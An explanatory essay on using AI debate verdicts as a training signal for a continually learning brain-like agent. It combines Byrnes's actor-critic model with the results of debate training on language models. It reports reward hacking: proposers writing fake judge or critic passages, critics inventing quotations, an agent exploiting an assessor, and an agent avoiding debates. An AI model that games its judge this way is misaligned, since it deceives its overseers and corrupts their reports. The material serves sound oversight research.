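# Debate verdicts as a reward signal for an agent that never stops learning

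## Debate and the agent that never stops learning

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to be honest when they give answers that people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a model standing in for one. The judge decides who won, and this verdict becomes the reward from which the debaters learn. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and they had in mind systems that engineers train for a while and then deploy.

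A brain-like agent is a hypothetical AI that learns and plans by methods like the human brain's and keeps learning for as long as it runs. Nobody has built one, so we have to predict the effect of a stream of debate verdicts on it by reasoning from how the algorithms work, with measurements on language models, animals and people as a partial guide.

### The debate game

Debate is meant to help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided. For some tasks, a person can show the machine what to do, and the machine imitates them. For others, such as a robot's backflip, the person cannot do the task but can recognize a good performance. For harder tasks, the person cannot do even that, because the flaw in a bad answer is too subtle to spot. A second AI could point out the flaw, but the person may not be able to tell whether the alleged flaw is real. The criticism must therefore be open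 to attack, and so must the attack on it, which leads in the limit to a full debate.

In the simplest version of debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge, who might be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Neither debater is told to lie, and both may defend the same answer. They improve through self-play, in which copies of a system play each other repeatedly and training strengthens whatever won. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go in much the same way.

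Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. The proposer, who offers an answer, says Alaska. The critic, who argues against it, says Bali. A judge who stopped there would pick Bali, because it sounds warmer. The proposer replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the critic replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers, and a proposer who suddenly switches to Hawaii loses. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game.

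This approach depends on a premise stated in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The intuition is that a lie has to fit all the facts around it, so the honest side needs to find only one that it doesn't fit. Colleagues at OpenAI tried the game informally, not as an experiment, using a photograph of a cat or a dog that the two players could see and the judge could not. Suppose the honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and the liar, who is arguing for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so if there is none, the liar needs another story. The honest player tended to win, according to the announcement that accompanied the paper, although the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a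 fair chance.

For a cleaner example from arithmetic, suppose a proposer claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The critic asks for the count in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 26, so at least one of them is also false, and the critic points out which. The proposer then has to split that half in the same way, and after about seven splits they are disputing whether one particular number is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false claim about a hundred numbers by checking some additions and a single number. The judge's work would grow only slowly with the size of the range, even when the range was far too large to count the primes directly.

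In general, if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time (computation that grows only moderately with the size of the question) can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The same judge, checking a single answer that nobody argues against, can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

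The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real ones won't. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) improves on this. One debater's expected payoff is the probability p that the judge accepts the claim, and the other's is 1 − p. Where a suitable protocol exists, the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger payoff even under a limit on computing time. The theorem establishes which strategies exist, but it doesn't guarantee that a learning process will find them. OpenAI conceded in 2018 that there was no guarantee of optimal play or of correct statements.

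The 2018 paper's one measured result comes from a small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, but could not fake them. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters were not trained. They chose each move by searching through thousands of simulated continuations with full access to the judge, so the results reflect play that was close to optimal and don't measure the effect of training on verdicts.

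The judge was also frozen, meaning that nobody updated it while the debaters played or trained. Irving and colleagues chose this because training the judge alongside the debaters would assume that somebody already knows the right answers. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but in debates it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the rules caused this, since players could reveal only inked pixels and so could never show a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. Even if they are right, strong players still found out where a particular judge was weak.

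Human judges tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias, and a critic may have no short reply that overcomes it. Irving and colleagues hope that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity matters, but they do not know whether people are above that threshold.

The 2018 paper uses debates to produce reward during training, rather than to question a finished model by setting another one against it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable systems, which is accurate but leaves out the role of training. The 2018 paper treats alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want, as something to deal with during training, because a badly trained system is hard to fix afterwards. Since people don't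 have time to judge all the debates, a model that learns to predict human verdicts can judge most of them. Once training is over, the debates can stop and the system can just state its answer. The hope is that thousands of debates will have taught it to give opening answers that would survive a debate.

### The brain-like agent

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the fullest account of a brain-like agent in a series of posts first published in 2022. He announces a large revision of the series in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), where he asks how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and thinks by the same principles as the brain. An AGI is an AI that can figure things out and get things done as humans and their societies do.

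"Brain-like" is meant loosely. An earlier post in the series, *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*, rules out any need for simulated neurons or for a copy of somebody's brain, and points out that people born without a sense of smell, or even without a cerebellum, can be perfectly intelligent. What has to match is the broad design of the algorithm. Byrnes's summary in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* is that it would differ from every known algorithm, but that the parts relevant to safety would look much like actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. "Model-based" means that the agent also has a picture of the world to plan with, and "actor-critic" that one part of it comes up with things to think or do while another part scores them. (That critic is a piece of software inside one agent and has nothing to do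 with the critic in a debate.)

The world model is everything the agent has learned about how things are and what leads to what. Because the agent builds it from experience, it is a large, tangled set of unlabelled concepts, some of which no human has. The reward function, by contrast, is code that the designers write themselves. According to Byrnes, its counterpart in people is mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, and it is why pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Programmers of a brain-like AGI could write any reward function they liked, so human-like algorithms do not imply human-like motives.

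The value estimate sits between the two. It is a learned prediction of how much reward a thought or plan will lead to. The agent needs one because it cannot query the reward function about hypothetical cases. As Byrnes explains in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, it finds out what is rewarding only by getting the reward. For example, an agent that has stubbed its toe on a chair predicts that stubbing it again would be bad, so it moves the chair.

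Such an agent predicts other things besides value. Byrnes calls any learned predictor that scores the current thought on one quantity a Thought Assessor. Suppose a person thinks of eating a salty cracker. A Thought Assessor predicts, from the thought alone, that salt is coming. The Steering Subsystem has no information about crackers, but it detects that the body is short of salt, so it sends a reward for having the thought. The thought stays and starts to guide action. If the scores had been bad, another thought would have replaced it. All this happens before any cracker is in reach, so the agent learns, moment by moment, about its own thinking as well as its behaviour.

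The quantity that drives the learning is the reward prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. The textbook formula is:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward on this step, V(now) is the value estimate before the step, V(next) is the estimate after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count a little less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent in the middle of a debate finds a document that supports its answer, and its value estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.60. No reward has arrived, so r is 0. With γ at 0.9, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.14. A positive δ means things are going better than expected, so the algorithm raises the old estimate. If it corrects a tenth of the error at each step, 0.40 becomes 0.414. The agent will then expect slightly more the next time it is in a similar position, even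 though the debate has no verdict yet.

The textbook version assumes that r comes purely from the world and V purely from what the agent has learned. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* notes that the cracker case breaks this division because the reward depends partly on a learned prediction. The post also concludes that such an agent is generally trying to bring about whatever its value estimates favour, not to maximise its reward. Reward prediction errors change those estimates, with crude rules of thumb determining which thoughts get the credit.

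The formula is standard, and programs that learn this way exist. The neuroscience is much less certain. Byrnes holds that the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch within a lifetime, and he names prominent people who would disagree, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. The dispute matters less here because engineers could build an agent this way even if the brain works differently.

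### Training that has no end

Developers train today's language models in phases. They first train a network to predict enormous amounts of text, then adjust it with examples and reinforcement learning, then freeze its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and release it. The released model can take in new facts from the text it is given, but its weights don't change.

A brain-like agent would learn by the same mechanism during training and after deployment, whereas a language model would need a different mechanism for each. In Byrnes's illustration, an agent believes that demand curves usually slope down, so a higher price for labour should mean fewer jobs, but it also believes that many studies find minimum wages cause no unemployment. It works out a subtler view that accommodates both beliefs, and builds on that view from then on. The same learning algorithm updates the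 agent's world model whether this happens during training or years later on the job. Byrnes thinks any system worth calling brain-like must be capable of this continual learning.

The contrast is slightly overstated. People also hold some things in mind briefly and then forget them, which looks more like a language model reading text than like a change to its weights, and developers do retrain and replace their models. But a released language model's weights stay fixed between versions, and engineers can test a model before releasing it.

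The 2018 design allows the debates to stop at test time, which assumes that learning stops too. A brain-like agent keeps learning, so either the verdicts continue for its whole working life, or they stop and it goes on learning from other rewards, which could change what the debates taught it. Irving and colleagues mention one way that even ordinary training could go wrong. Debaters that become honest could forget how to answer lies, because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to the next one. Engineers who see this happen to a language model can release an earlier version. They could also restore an earlier copy of a brain-like agent, but the copy would start learning again as soon as it ran.

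Researchers disagree about whether anyone will build AGI this way. In the 2024 revision of *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes put the chance that AGI will be brain-like enough for his series to be very relevant at well over 50%. In 2026 he guessed that superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, though he said it could come sooner or later than that. He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating people and so cannot get far beyond what people have already worked out. His test is whether a model can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Some machine-learning researchers expect instead that systems like today's will reach AGI too soon for any other approach to matter. Byrnes grants that if they are right, and AGI of that kind is five years off, there is little reason to study the brain-like kind.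 Developers could also combine the two approaches by adding continual learning and explicit planning to a language model, and much of what follows from those two features would then apply.

For debate, an agent like this raises four questions that the original proposal could mostly leave alone.

- Where does the verdict go in? The designers might write it into the reward function, or use it to train a Thought Assessor, or let the agent learn of it as one more fact about the world. These would teach different things.
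- How does credit get from the verdict back to the thoughts behind it? Byrnes expects an agent like this to need many rewards per second, and a debate yields one verdict, at the end.
- How do the judge and the agent drift apart? Irving and colleagues allow debaters to remember past debates, and argue that in a zero-sum game this leaves optimal play unchanged. The argument does not cover a judge whose standards move, or an agent whose new concepts the judge has never met.
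- Does the agent learn to win, or to be right? Under optimal play before a good enough judge these come to the same thing. Byrnes doubts that they would for an agent whose reward depends on what a judge can see, and experiments that trained language models on verdicts give only indirect evidence about an agent that keeps on learning.

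## Where a verdict can enter the agent's learning

Suppose a brain-like agent works as an engineering adviser. It concludes that road salt caused the cracks in a bridge, a critic argues that overloaded lorries did, and the judge decides for the agent. The verdict is recorded as a number, and the designers must decide how to use it. They could make it the agent's reward. They could use it to train a predictor of which thoughts would win debates, and reward the agent according to the prediction. Or they could let the agent learn of the verdict the way a human adviser might read in the newspaper that an inquiry had agreed with her.

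The update rules below are standard and used in existing programs, but their effects on a brain-like agent are derived from the rules. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

### The verdict as reward

The simplest reward function returns the verdict when the debate ends and zero at every other moment. Write v for the verdict, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. At the last step there is nothing further to predict, so the reward prediction error is just the verdict minus what the agent expected:

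δ = v − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate. If the agent valued its closing position at 0.60 and α is 0.1, a win raises the estimate to 0.64 and a loss lowers it to 0.54. Over many debates the estimate settles near the fraction of such positions that win. The same error also makes the thoughts that were active at the time more or less likely to come to mind again, although its effect on thoughts from much earlier in the debate is delayed and indirect.

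A reward based on a debate verdict is easy to code. This matters because the reward function cannot look up a concept such as truth in the agent's world model, where nothing is labelled. A commenter on Byrnes's series pointed out that a simple routine can detect sugar and send a reward, but nobody knows how to write one that detects human flourishing. Similarly, a simple routine can read a verdict, but nobody knows how to write one that detects truth.

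Choosing the reward doesn't determine what the agent will want. A comment on *Reward Function Design* distinguishes designing a reward function from designing a motivation. If programmers could fully specify the motivation they wanted in code, they could put it straight into the planner and do without reinforcement learning. Since they can't, they have to write a reward function and see which motivation results.

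An agent that gets zero reward for undebated thoughts would learn an unwanted motivation to provoke debates. Suppose that one thought in 100 goes to debate and that a certain kind of thought wins half its debates. The average reward for this kind of thought is 0.005. A more provocative kind that also wins half its debates, but goes to debate half the time, has an average reward of 0.25. That is fifty times as much, though these thoughts are no more accurate.

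The designers could score a win as +0.5 and a loss as −0.5, so an evenly matched debate gives zero reward on average. The agent would then gain by getting into debates it expects to win, on easy questions or against weak critics. If the designers picked thoughts for debate at random, the agent couldn't provoke debates, but it could still spend its time thinking about easy questions.

Another remedy is to send the verdict to only part of the agent. *Reward Is Not Enough* discusses a songbird in which one part of the brain chooses the muscle commands during a song and another decides whether to practise singing or look for food. The two parts don't need the same reward signal. Similarly, verdicts could train the agent's choice of arguments while other rewards govern what it works on and whether it argues at all. It isn't clear how well the analogy holds, because in a brain-like agent the same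 machinery produces the thoughts "make this argument" and "work on this question".

### The verdict as a training target

The designers could instead use verdicts to train a Thought Assessor that predicts whether the current thought would win a debate. Write A(x) for its score on a thought x. Whenever such a thought goes to debate, the verdict corrects the score:

A(x) ← A(x) + α(v − A(x))

This is supervised learning, in which a predictor adjusts its output towards a known answer. The reward function then sets r = A(x) for every thought the agent has, whether or not anyone debates it, and the value estimates learn from that reward as usual. The agent can therefore get many rewards a second even if the judge gives only one verdict a day.

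The assessor takes as input a thought that nobody has argued against yet and that the agent may never put into words. In the 2018 debate proposal, by contrast, the model that learns to predict human verdicts is given a finished debate.

Byrnes sketched the closest published design in reply to the commenter with the sugar example. He called it a lousy method that had a more than zero chance of working, given much more thought. The agent watches lots of videos. People label them second by second, marking good examples of human flourishing and moments when somebody says "human flourishing". The labels train an assessor, which would probably link most strongly to the agent's own concept of human flourishing, and somewhat to related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom. The designers then deploy the agent and reward each thought in proportion to how strongly it activates the assessor. For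 debate, verdicts would replace the video labels.

The commenter doubted that the assessor would generalize. If the agent kept getting more intelligent after deployment, nobody could tell whether the assessor was applying the label wrongly to the agent's new thoughts. Byrnes agreed this was a problem. Verdicts are a bit better than video labels here because they can keep arriving during deployment, and any large gap between A(x) and v would be visible. But this only checks the thoughts that people choose to debate.

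Byrnes also worries about what he calls the first-person problem. A video of Alice deceiving Bob might teach the agent to dislike deception in general, when its designers want it to dislike being deceptive itself. An agent that can't stand anybody being deceptive might take drastic action against the people who are. Debate verdicts avoid this problem, since they are labels on the agent's own arguments. But Byrnes regards labelling an agent's own actions as the scary alternative, because the actions may be dangerous and the labels don't distinguish saying something dishonest from getting caught doing so. In a debate, a lie that the critic misses gets the same label as the truth.

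Even with perfect labels, it would be hard to know what the assessor had learned to detect. Byrnes raises this problem in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), asking how anyone would know that a pattern of activity stood for human flourishing and not for a person saying "human flourishing" in a video. He would look at when the pattern is active and what it connects to. In a debate assessor, the pattern behind the high scores might stand for "this is well supported" or "this sounds like an expert". If the two usually go together in the debates, the verdicts alone can't show which one the assessor learned.

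Finally, a capable agent would search for whatever scores highest. Byrnes notes that a concept like human flourishing is a fuzzy bundle of associations that no future world would match perfectly. The best match an agent could find might be bizarre, such as an endless game of The Sims in place of real people. He is cautiously optimistic about building a monitor that detects when the agent is in unfamiliar territory, for instance when an assessor becomes very uncertain or several assessors disagree in new ways. The monitor could then veto the thought, but this might make the agent too cautious to do anything. With debate, the monitor could instead send those thoughts to a judge. The judge would then spend time where the assessor is least reliable, though this wouldn't help with thoughts that the assessor gets wrong with full confidence.

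### How long the assessor stays wrong

Suppose the assessor gives a certain class of thoughts a score of 0.8, but these thoughts would really win only half their debates. The error is 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, each debate removes a tenth of the remaining error on average, so after n debates the expected error is

0.3 × 0.9ⁿ

Cutting the surplus tenfold, from 0.3 to 0.03 per thought, requires 0.9ⁿ = 0.1, which gives n ≈ 21.9, or about 22 debates. If one thought in 100 goes to debate, the agent has about 2,200 thoughts of this kind during that time and acts on their inflated scores. An accurate assessor would have given those thoughts 1,100 units of reward in total. This one gives about 1,370, because the surplus shrinks slowly. The agent also updates its value estimates using the surplus, including its estimates for the plans that led to these thoughts.

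Raising the learning rate to 0.5 would reduce the number of debates needed to four, or about 400 thoughts. But each new verdict would count for half of the score, so one lucky win would move a score from 0.5 to 0.75.

Using the verdict directly as reward would not speed up the correction. A value estimate of 0.8 for positions that win half their debates also needs about 22 debates to lose nine-tenths of its error. However, the agent would be rewarded only for debates it wins, so it could gain from the judge's mistakes but not from imagined victories. An assessor picks up the judge's mistakes from the labels and adds its own, which the agent can exploit between debates, when no judge is present. For example, the assessor might give a high score to the thought "I have a crushing reply to that" even when there is no such reply. The agent could then keep getting reward for feeling sure of itself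 until somebody holds the debate.

On the other hand, an assessor removes the incentive to provoke debates, because a thought earns the same reward whether or not it goes to the judge. The agent might even come to prefer avoiding debates on subjects where its thoughts are scored too high, since each debate would tend to lower its future reward. An agent that understands its own training could work this out.

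Under either arrangement, scores that are too low are harder to fix than scores that are too high. The agent keeps having thoughts that it overrates, so some of them reach the judge, but it drops thoughts that it underrates, often before acting on them, which leaves nothing to debate. A class of sound but unfashionable arguments could lose its first few debates by chance and never be debated again. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is exploration, which here means making the agent try some low-scoring thoughts anyway and sending a few of those to debate.

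### The verdict as an observation

The designers could also leave the reward function alone and let the agent learn the verdict as it learns about the weather. Only the world model then changes directly. A simple version of the update is Bayes' rule, which combines what the agent believed before with how reliable it takes the judge to be. Let p be the agent's probability that its answer is right and q the probability that the judge picks the right side. If exactly one side is right, then after a loss:

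p(new) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose the agent is 70% sure about the road salt and thinks the judge is right 80% of the time. After losing, it should be about 37% sure. If it had been 99.9% sure, because it had seen laboratory results that the judge hadn't, it would still be more than 99% sure and would mainly conclude that this judge is bad at metallurgy. Treating the verdict as an observation has the advantage of letting the agent allow for the judge being wrong, which neither of the other arrangements does. When the verdict is a reward, a loss counts the same however good the judge is. But an agent that is wrong and sure of itself can use the same reasoning to dismiss a judge who is right.

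A change of belief doesn't motivate anything by itself. If the agent already cares about being right, a drop in its confidence from 70% to 37% makes it less inclined to send its report and more inclined to take another sample from the bridge. If it doesn't care about being right, it is only better informed, partly about what judges find convincing, and it could use that knowledge for whatever it does care about.

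So the designers would need some other way to make the agent care. *Plan for mediocre alignment* proposes finding a concept in the agent's world model and setting its value directly. Byrnes compares this to hearing the person you most admire announce that the moon is awesome. Afterwards you like thinking about the moon, and you would strongly object to a villain blowing it up. His example for an AGI is human flourishing, but "being right" could be another candidate. In *My AGI safety research* (2025) he still lists this approach as one of his two sketchy plans for technical alignment.

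Byrnes argues that someone who loves the moon wouldn't tape a paper circle to the ceiling and convince himself it was the moon, because he would judge that plan by his current values, and by those values the paper isn't the moon. A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* replied that people do this sort of thing all the time, because they can't value what they can't perceive. If all you have ever known of the moon is a white disc overhead, you will protect the disc. If somebody then tells you that the real moon is a distant rock, you will judge that idea by your current values too, and find that it gives you a moon that is much harder to protect. Judging changes by current values is supposed to keep good values from going bad, but it also keeps bad values from improving. The commenter's example was bodybuilders who inject synthol to look muscular. Byrnes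 didn't accept it, since people take up bodybuilding for many reasons and some may have wanted only the look.

He has a point about the bodybuilders, but the commenter's general worry seems right for debate. An agent can observe that the judge agreed with it, but usually not whether it was right. If it learned its concept of being right mostly from debates, the concept that the designers find and reinforce may be closer to "the judge agreed". It would be safer for the agent to learn the concept first from questions that can be checked another way, such as whether a proof passes computer verification or whether a bridge is still standing after ten years.

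### Keeping verdicts in a separate value component

A working agent would have other sources of reward besides verdicts, and an ordinary value estimate blends them into one number. If the agent puts a value of 0.90 on a draft report, its designers can't tell whether it expects the report to follow their instructions or to impress a judge. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), Byrnes proposes that the reward function should pass on its components separately, and that the agent should learn a value estimate for each. The learning rule stays the same, with one copy for each component i:

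δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

The agent adds up the components only when it needs a single number, either to compare two thoughts or to strengthen the thoughts that did better than expected. With a plain sum, it behaves exactly as it would with one blended estimate. Byrnes expects this to add a few percent to the computation, reasoning, without a measurement, that the value estimates are small compared with the world model. Commenters on the post pointed out that the technique is established, citing earlier systems with several learned predictions. One was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 and had extra prediction outputs that its developers used mostly for diagnostics.

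To see what a separate verdict component would reveal, suppose the agent is choosing between two drafts of its bridge report.

| Value component (invented numbers) | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected verdict | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Following instructions | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Matching the measurements | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The designers can see that the agent picks draft A only because it expects to win a debate. If they don't want this, they can halve the weight on the verdict component. Draft A then scores 0.55 and draft B 0.75, so the agent immediately switches to draft B.

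With a blended estimate, the change would take longer. Byrnes imagines an alien who deletes your desire for the admiration of people you look up to. You'd keep telling jokes for a while, noticing each time that you no longer enjoyed the laughter. Much later you might stop watching football, which you had never realized you watched to fit in. One commenter objected that this describes learning without a world model, and that an agent with one could foresee that admiration would no longer be rewarding and change its plans immediately. Psychologists use the speed of such changes to tell which kind of learning a mouse is using. Byrnes didn't entirely agree, because learning with a world model and learning without one each include many different algorithms.

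Even with separate components, the agent would still think of the arguments that used to win, out of habit, and would reject them only when it evaluated them. Byrnes thinks this is probably good enough for safety, because the dangerous plans are new and clever, and an agent can hardly come up with such plans without consulting its value estimates.

The components don't have to be added, either. In the 2021 post, Byrnes suggests taking their minimum, so that the agent does only what scores well on every component. Draft B would win under that rule, by 0.20 to 0.10. He has since said that adding safety-related scores is probably a bad way to combine them, because a plan could fail terribly on most of them and make up for it with an astronomical score on one. Capping the verdict component would limit this problem, because a draft persuasive enough to reach the cap would get no extra reward for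 being more persuasive.

The designers could not tell from the verdict component why the agent expects to win. Draft A could get 0.70 because its evidence is excellent or because the judge is easy to persuade. They could learn more by adding another component for debates on questions whose answers they already know, with rewards based on correctness regardless of the judge's decision. They would then have good reason to investigate any thought that scored high on expected verdicts but low on expected correctness.

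### Win-or-loss verdicts and stated confidence

So far v has been 1 or 0, but a judge can also state a degree of confidence. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes training debaters on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in one side's answer, that side gets a small positive reward and the other a small negative one. The judge may stay at 50-50 even when one debater has clearly argued better, if that debater hasn't made a complete case. Bowman is happy for many debates to end undecided, as long as the judge is right when there is a decision.

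A win-or-loss verdict gives the agent the same reward whether it barely or completely persuades the judge. Suppose the agent values its position at 0.60 and the judge ends up 51% in its favour. If the verdict is recorded as a win, it is 1, so δ is 0.40 and the agent strengthens what it did. If the verdict is recorded as the judge's stated confidence, it is 0.51, so δ is −0.09 and the agent slightly weakens what it did.

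Stated confidence is also less noisy. In the assessor example, thoughts that win half their debates produce a series of ones and zeros. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score keeps fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the judge instead reported confidences that averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score's standard deviation would be only about 0.02. The designers could then use a higher learning rate, so the assessor would be wrong for fewer thoughts.

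Win-or-loss verdicts train the assessor to predict how often the judge sides with an argument, while stated confidences train it to predict how confident the judge will be. If the judge sides with an argument ten times out of ten, at 60% confidence each time, win-or-loss verdicts push the argument's score towards 1 and stated confidences push it towards 0.6. If designers mixed the two kinds of record, the scores would not measure either quantity.

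Graded verdicts also give the agent a reason to keep persuading the judge after it has done enough to win. If the judge is already sure to decide for the agent, raising the judge's confidence from 90% to 99% earns nothing under win-or-loss scoring but earns more under graded scoring, even if the evidence supports only 90%. Graded scoring therefore depends on judges whose confidence follows the evidence, and human judges may not always meet this condition. In a study that Bowman describes, human judges questioned human debaters about long stories that the judges could see only in excerpts. After months of practice, the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. In those cases, a graded verdict would have given the wrong side nearly the full reward for a win.

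## What happened when language models were trained on verdicts

Researchers who train language models to debate have mostly used the simplest arrangement, with the verdict as the reward. Their models learn from short, separate debates and then stop learning. But the experiments still provide measured evidence about whether a weak judge's verdicts teach a debater to be right more often or only to win more often, which can't be determined from the update rules alone.

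*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward instead of a person. The team trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Every problem had a known answer, which the team used to measure accuracy but kept out of the debate training.

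### Training against a weaker judge

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that stayed frozen throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The debater was a larger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which started out slightly worse than the judge but overtook the judge after a little training. With one set of weights, the debater played both the proposer, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which wrote a short argument against the solution. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct.

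The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the proposer's reward was the share of votes it won. If the proposer won six votes, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The verdict therefore gives partial credit, but it measures how often the judge votes for the proposer, not how confident the judge is.

For comparison, the team also trained a proposer with no critic on the same judge's verdicts, and another on the true answers. On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between learning from the judge alone and learning from the truth:

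(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain is only about two percentage points, and the 45% is uncertain because the team trained on the true answers only once. The figure would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The team calculates a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but concedes that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

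For an agent that never stops learning, the results after accuracy peaked matter more. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but with a critic its accuracy stayed near the peak for the rest of training. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

Kenton and colleagues track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when a judge's decisions match the truth perfectly and about 0 when they are no better than chance. Unlike plain accuracy, it is always low for a judge who accepts nearly everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 73 of 100 solutions are correct. At first the judge accepts 65 of the correct ones and 7 of the 27 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.62. After the proposer has learned some tricks, the judge accepts 72 of the correct ones and 22 of the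 wrong ones. The number of solutions judged correctly falls only from 85 to 77, but the coefficient falls to 0.32. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.94, though no more of its solutions are correct. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

A proposer trained without a critic learned to trick the judge by writing passages into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A proposer trained against a critic didn't develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

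The reward also overrode the debaters' instructions. Some critics were told to act as honest brokers and confirm correct solutions, and others to present the strongest evidence against the proposer. By the end of training, both groups behaved the same way. Critics often conceded early on that a solution was right, but they rarely did so later, since conceding brings a critic almost no reward. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, and sometimes revealed the instruction by writing things like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training it ignored the instruction, and accuracy peaked about as high as usual. They call this a mild test because they put the bad motive in a prompt rather than training it into the model.

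They also tested a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and had to keep its visible answer under fifty words. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with one critique, although the reply had made no difference with the normal judge. The debates were ugly, though, with critics inventing quotations and claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and proposers answering in capital letters.

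### How critics took over

All these results depend on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. If every solution loses, the proposer gets the same reward whether or not it is right, so it can no longer learn any mathematics from the verdicts. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, kept the game balanced. At 150 words the critic grew more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but accuracy held up.

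The critic has an advantage because it moves second. It can fit its attack to the proposer's solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players. But the 150-word limit that keeps the critic from pressuring the judge may also leave it too little room to explain a subtle error.

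Ignorance was only part of the critic's problem. In a side experiment, the team used the true answers to train a critic. It learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The team suggests that the judge may be too noisy to learn from or too hard to persuade.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind a critic that lies. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they plan to keep only the proposer's first answer after training. But it bothers them that the critic spent so much of its effort on bold type, capitals and announcements of catastrophic flaws.

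In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, another team placed looser limits on the critics. The team trained Qwen3-30B debaters on an easier set of mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the frozen judge. The proposals became more accurate throughout training, and debate's results fell between those of the proposer-only version and training on true answers. But in four-turn debates, the judge began to reject many more correct proposals after about 50 training steps. The critics had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language. Some first agreed that the proposal looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a judge as strong as the debaters, critics developed this habit more slowly, but debate had no clear advantage over the other methods. The published curves come from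 a single random seed, so the exact ranking of the methods could be due to chance.

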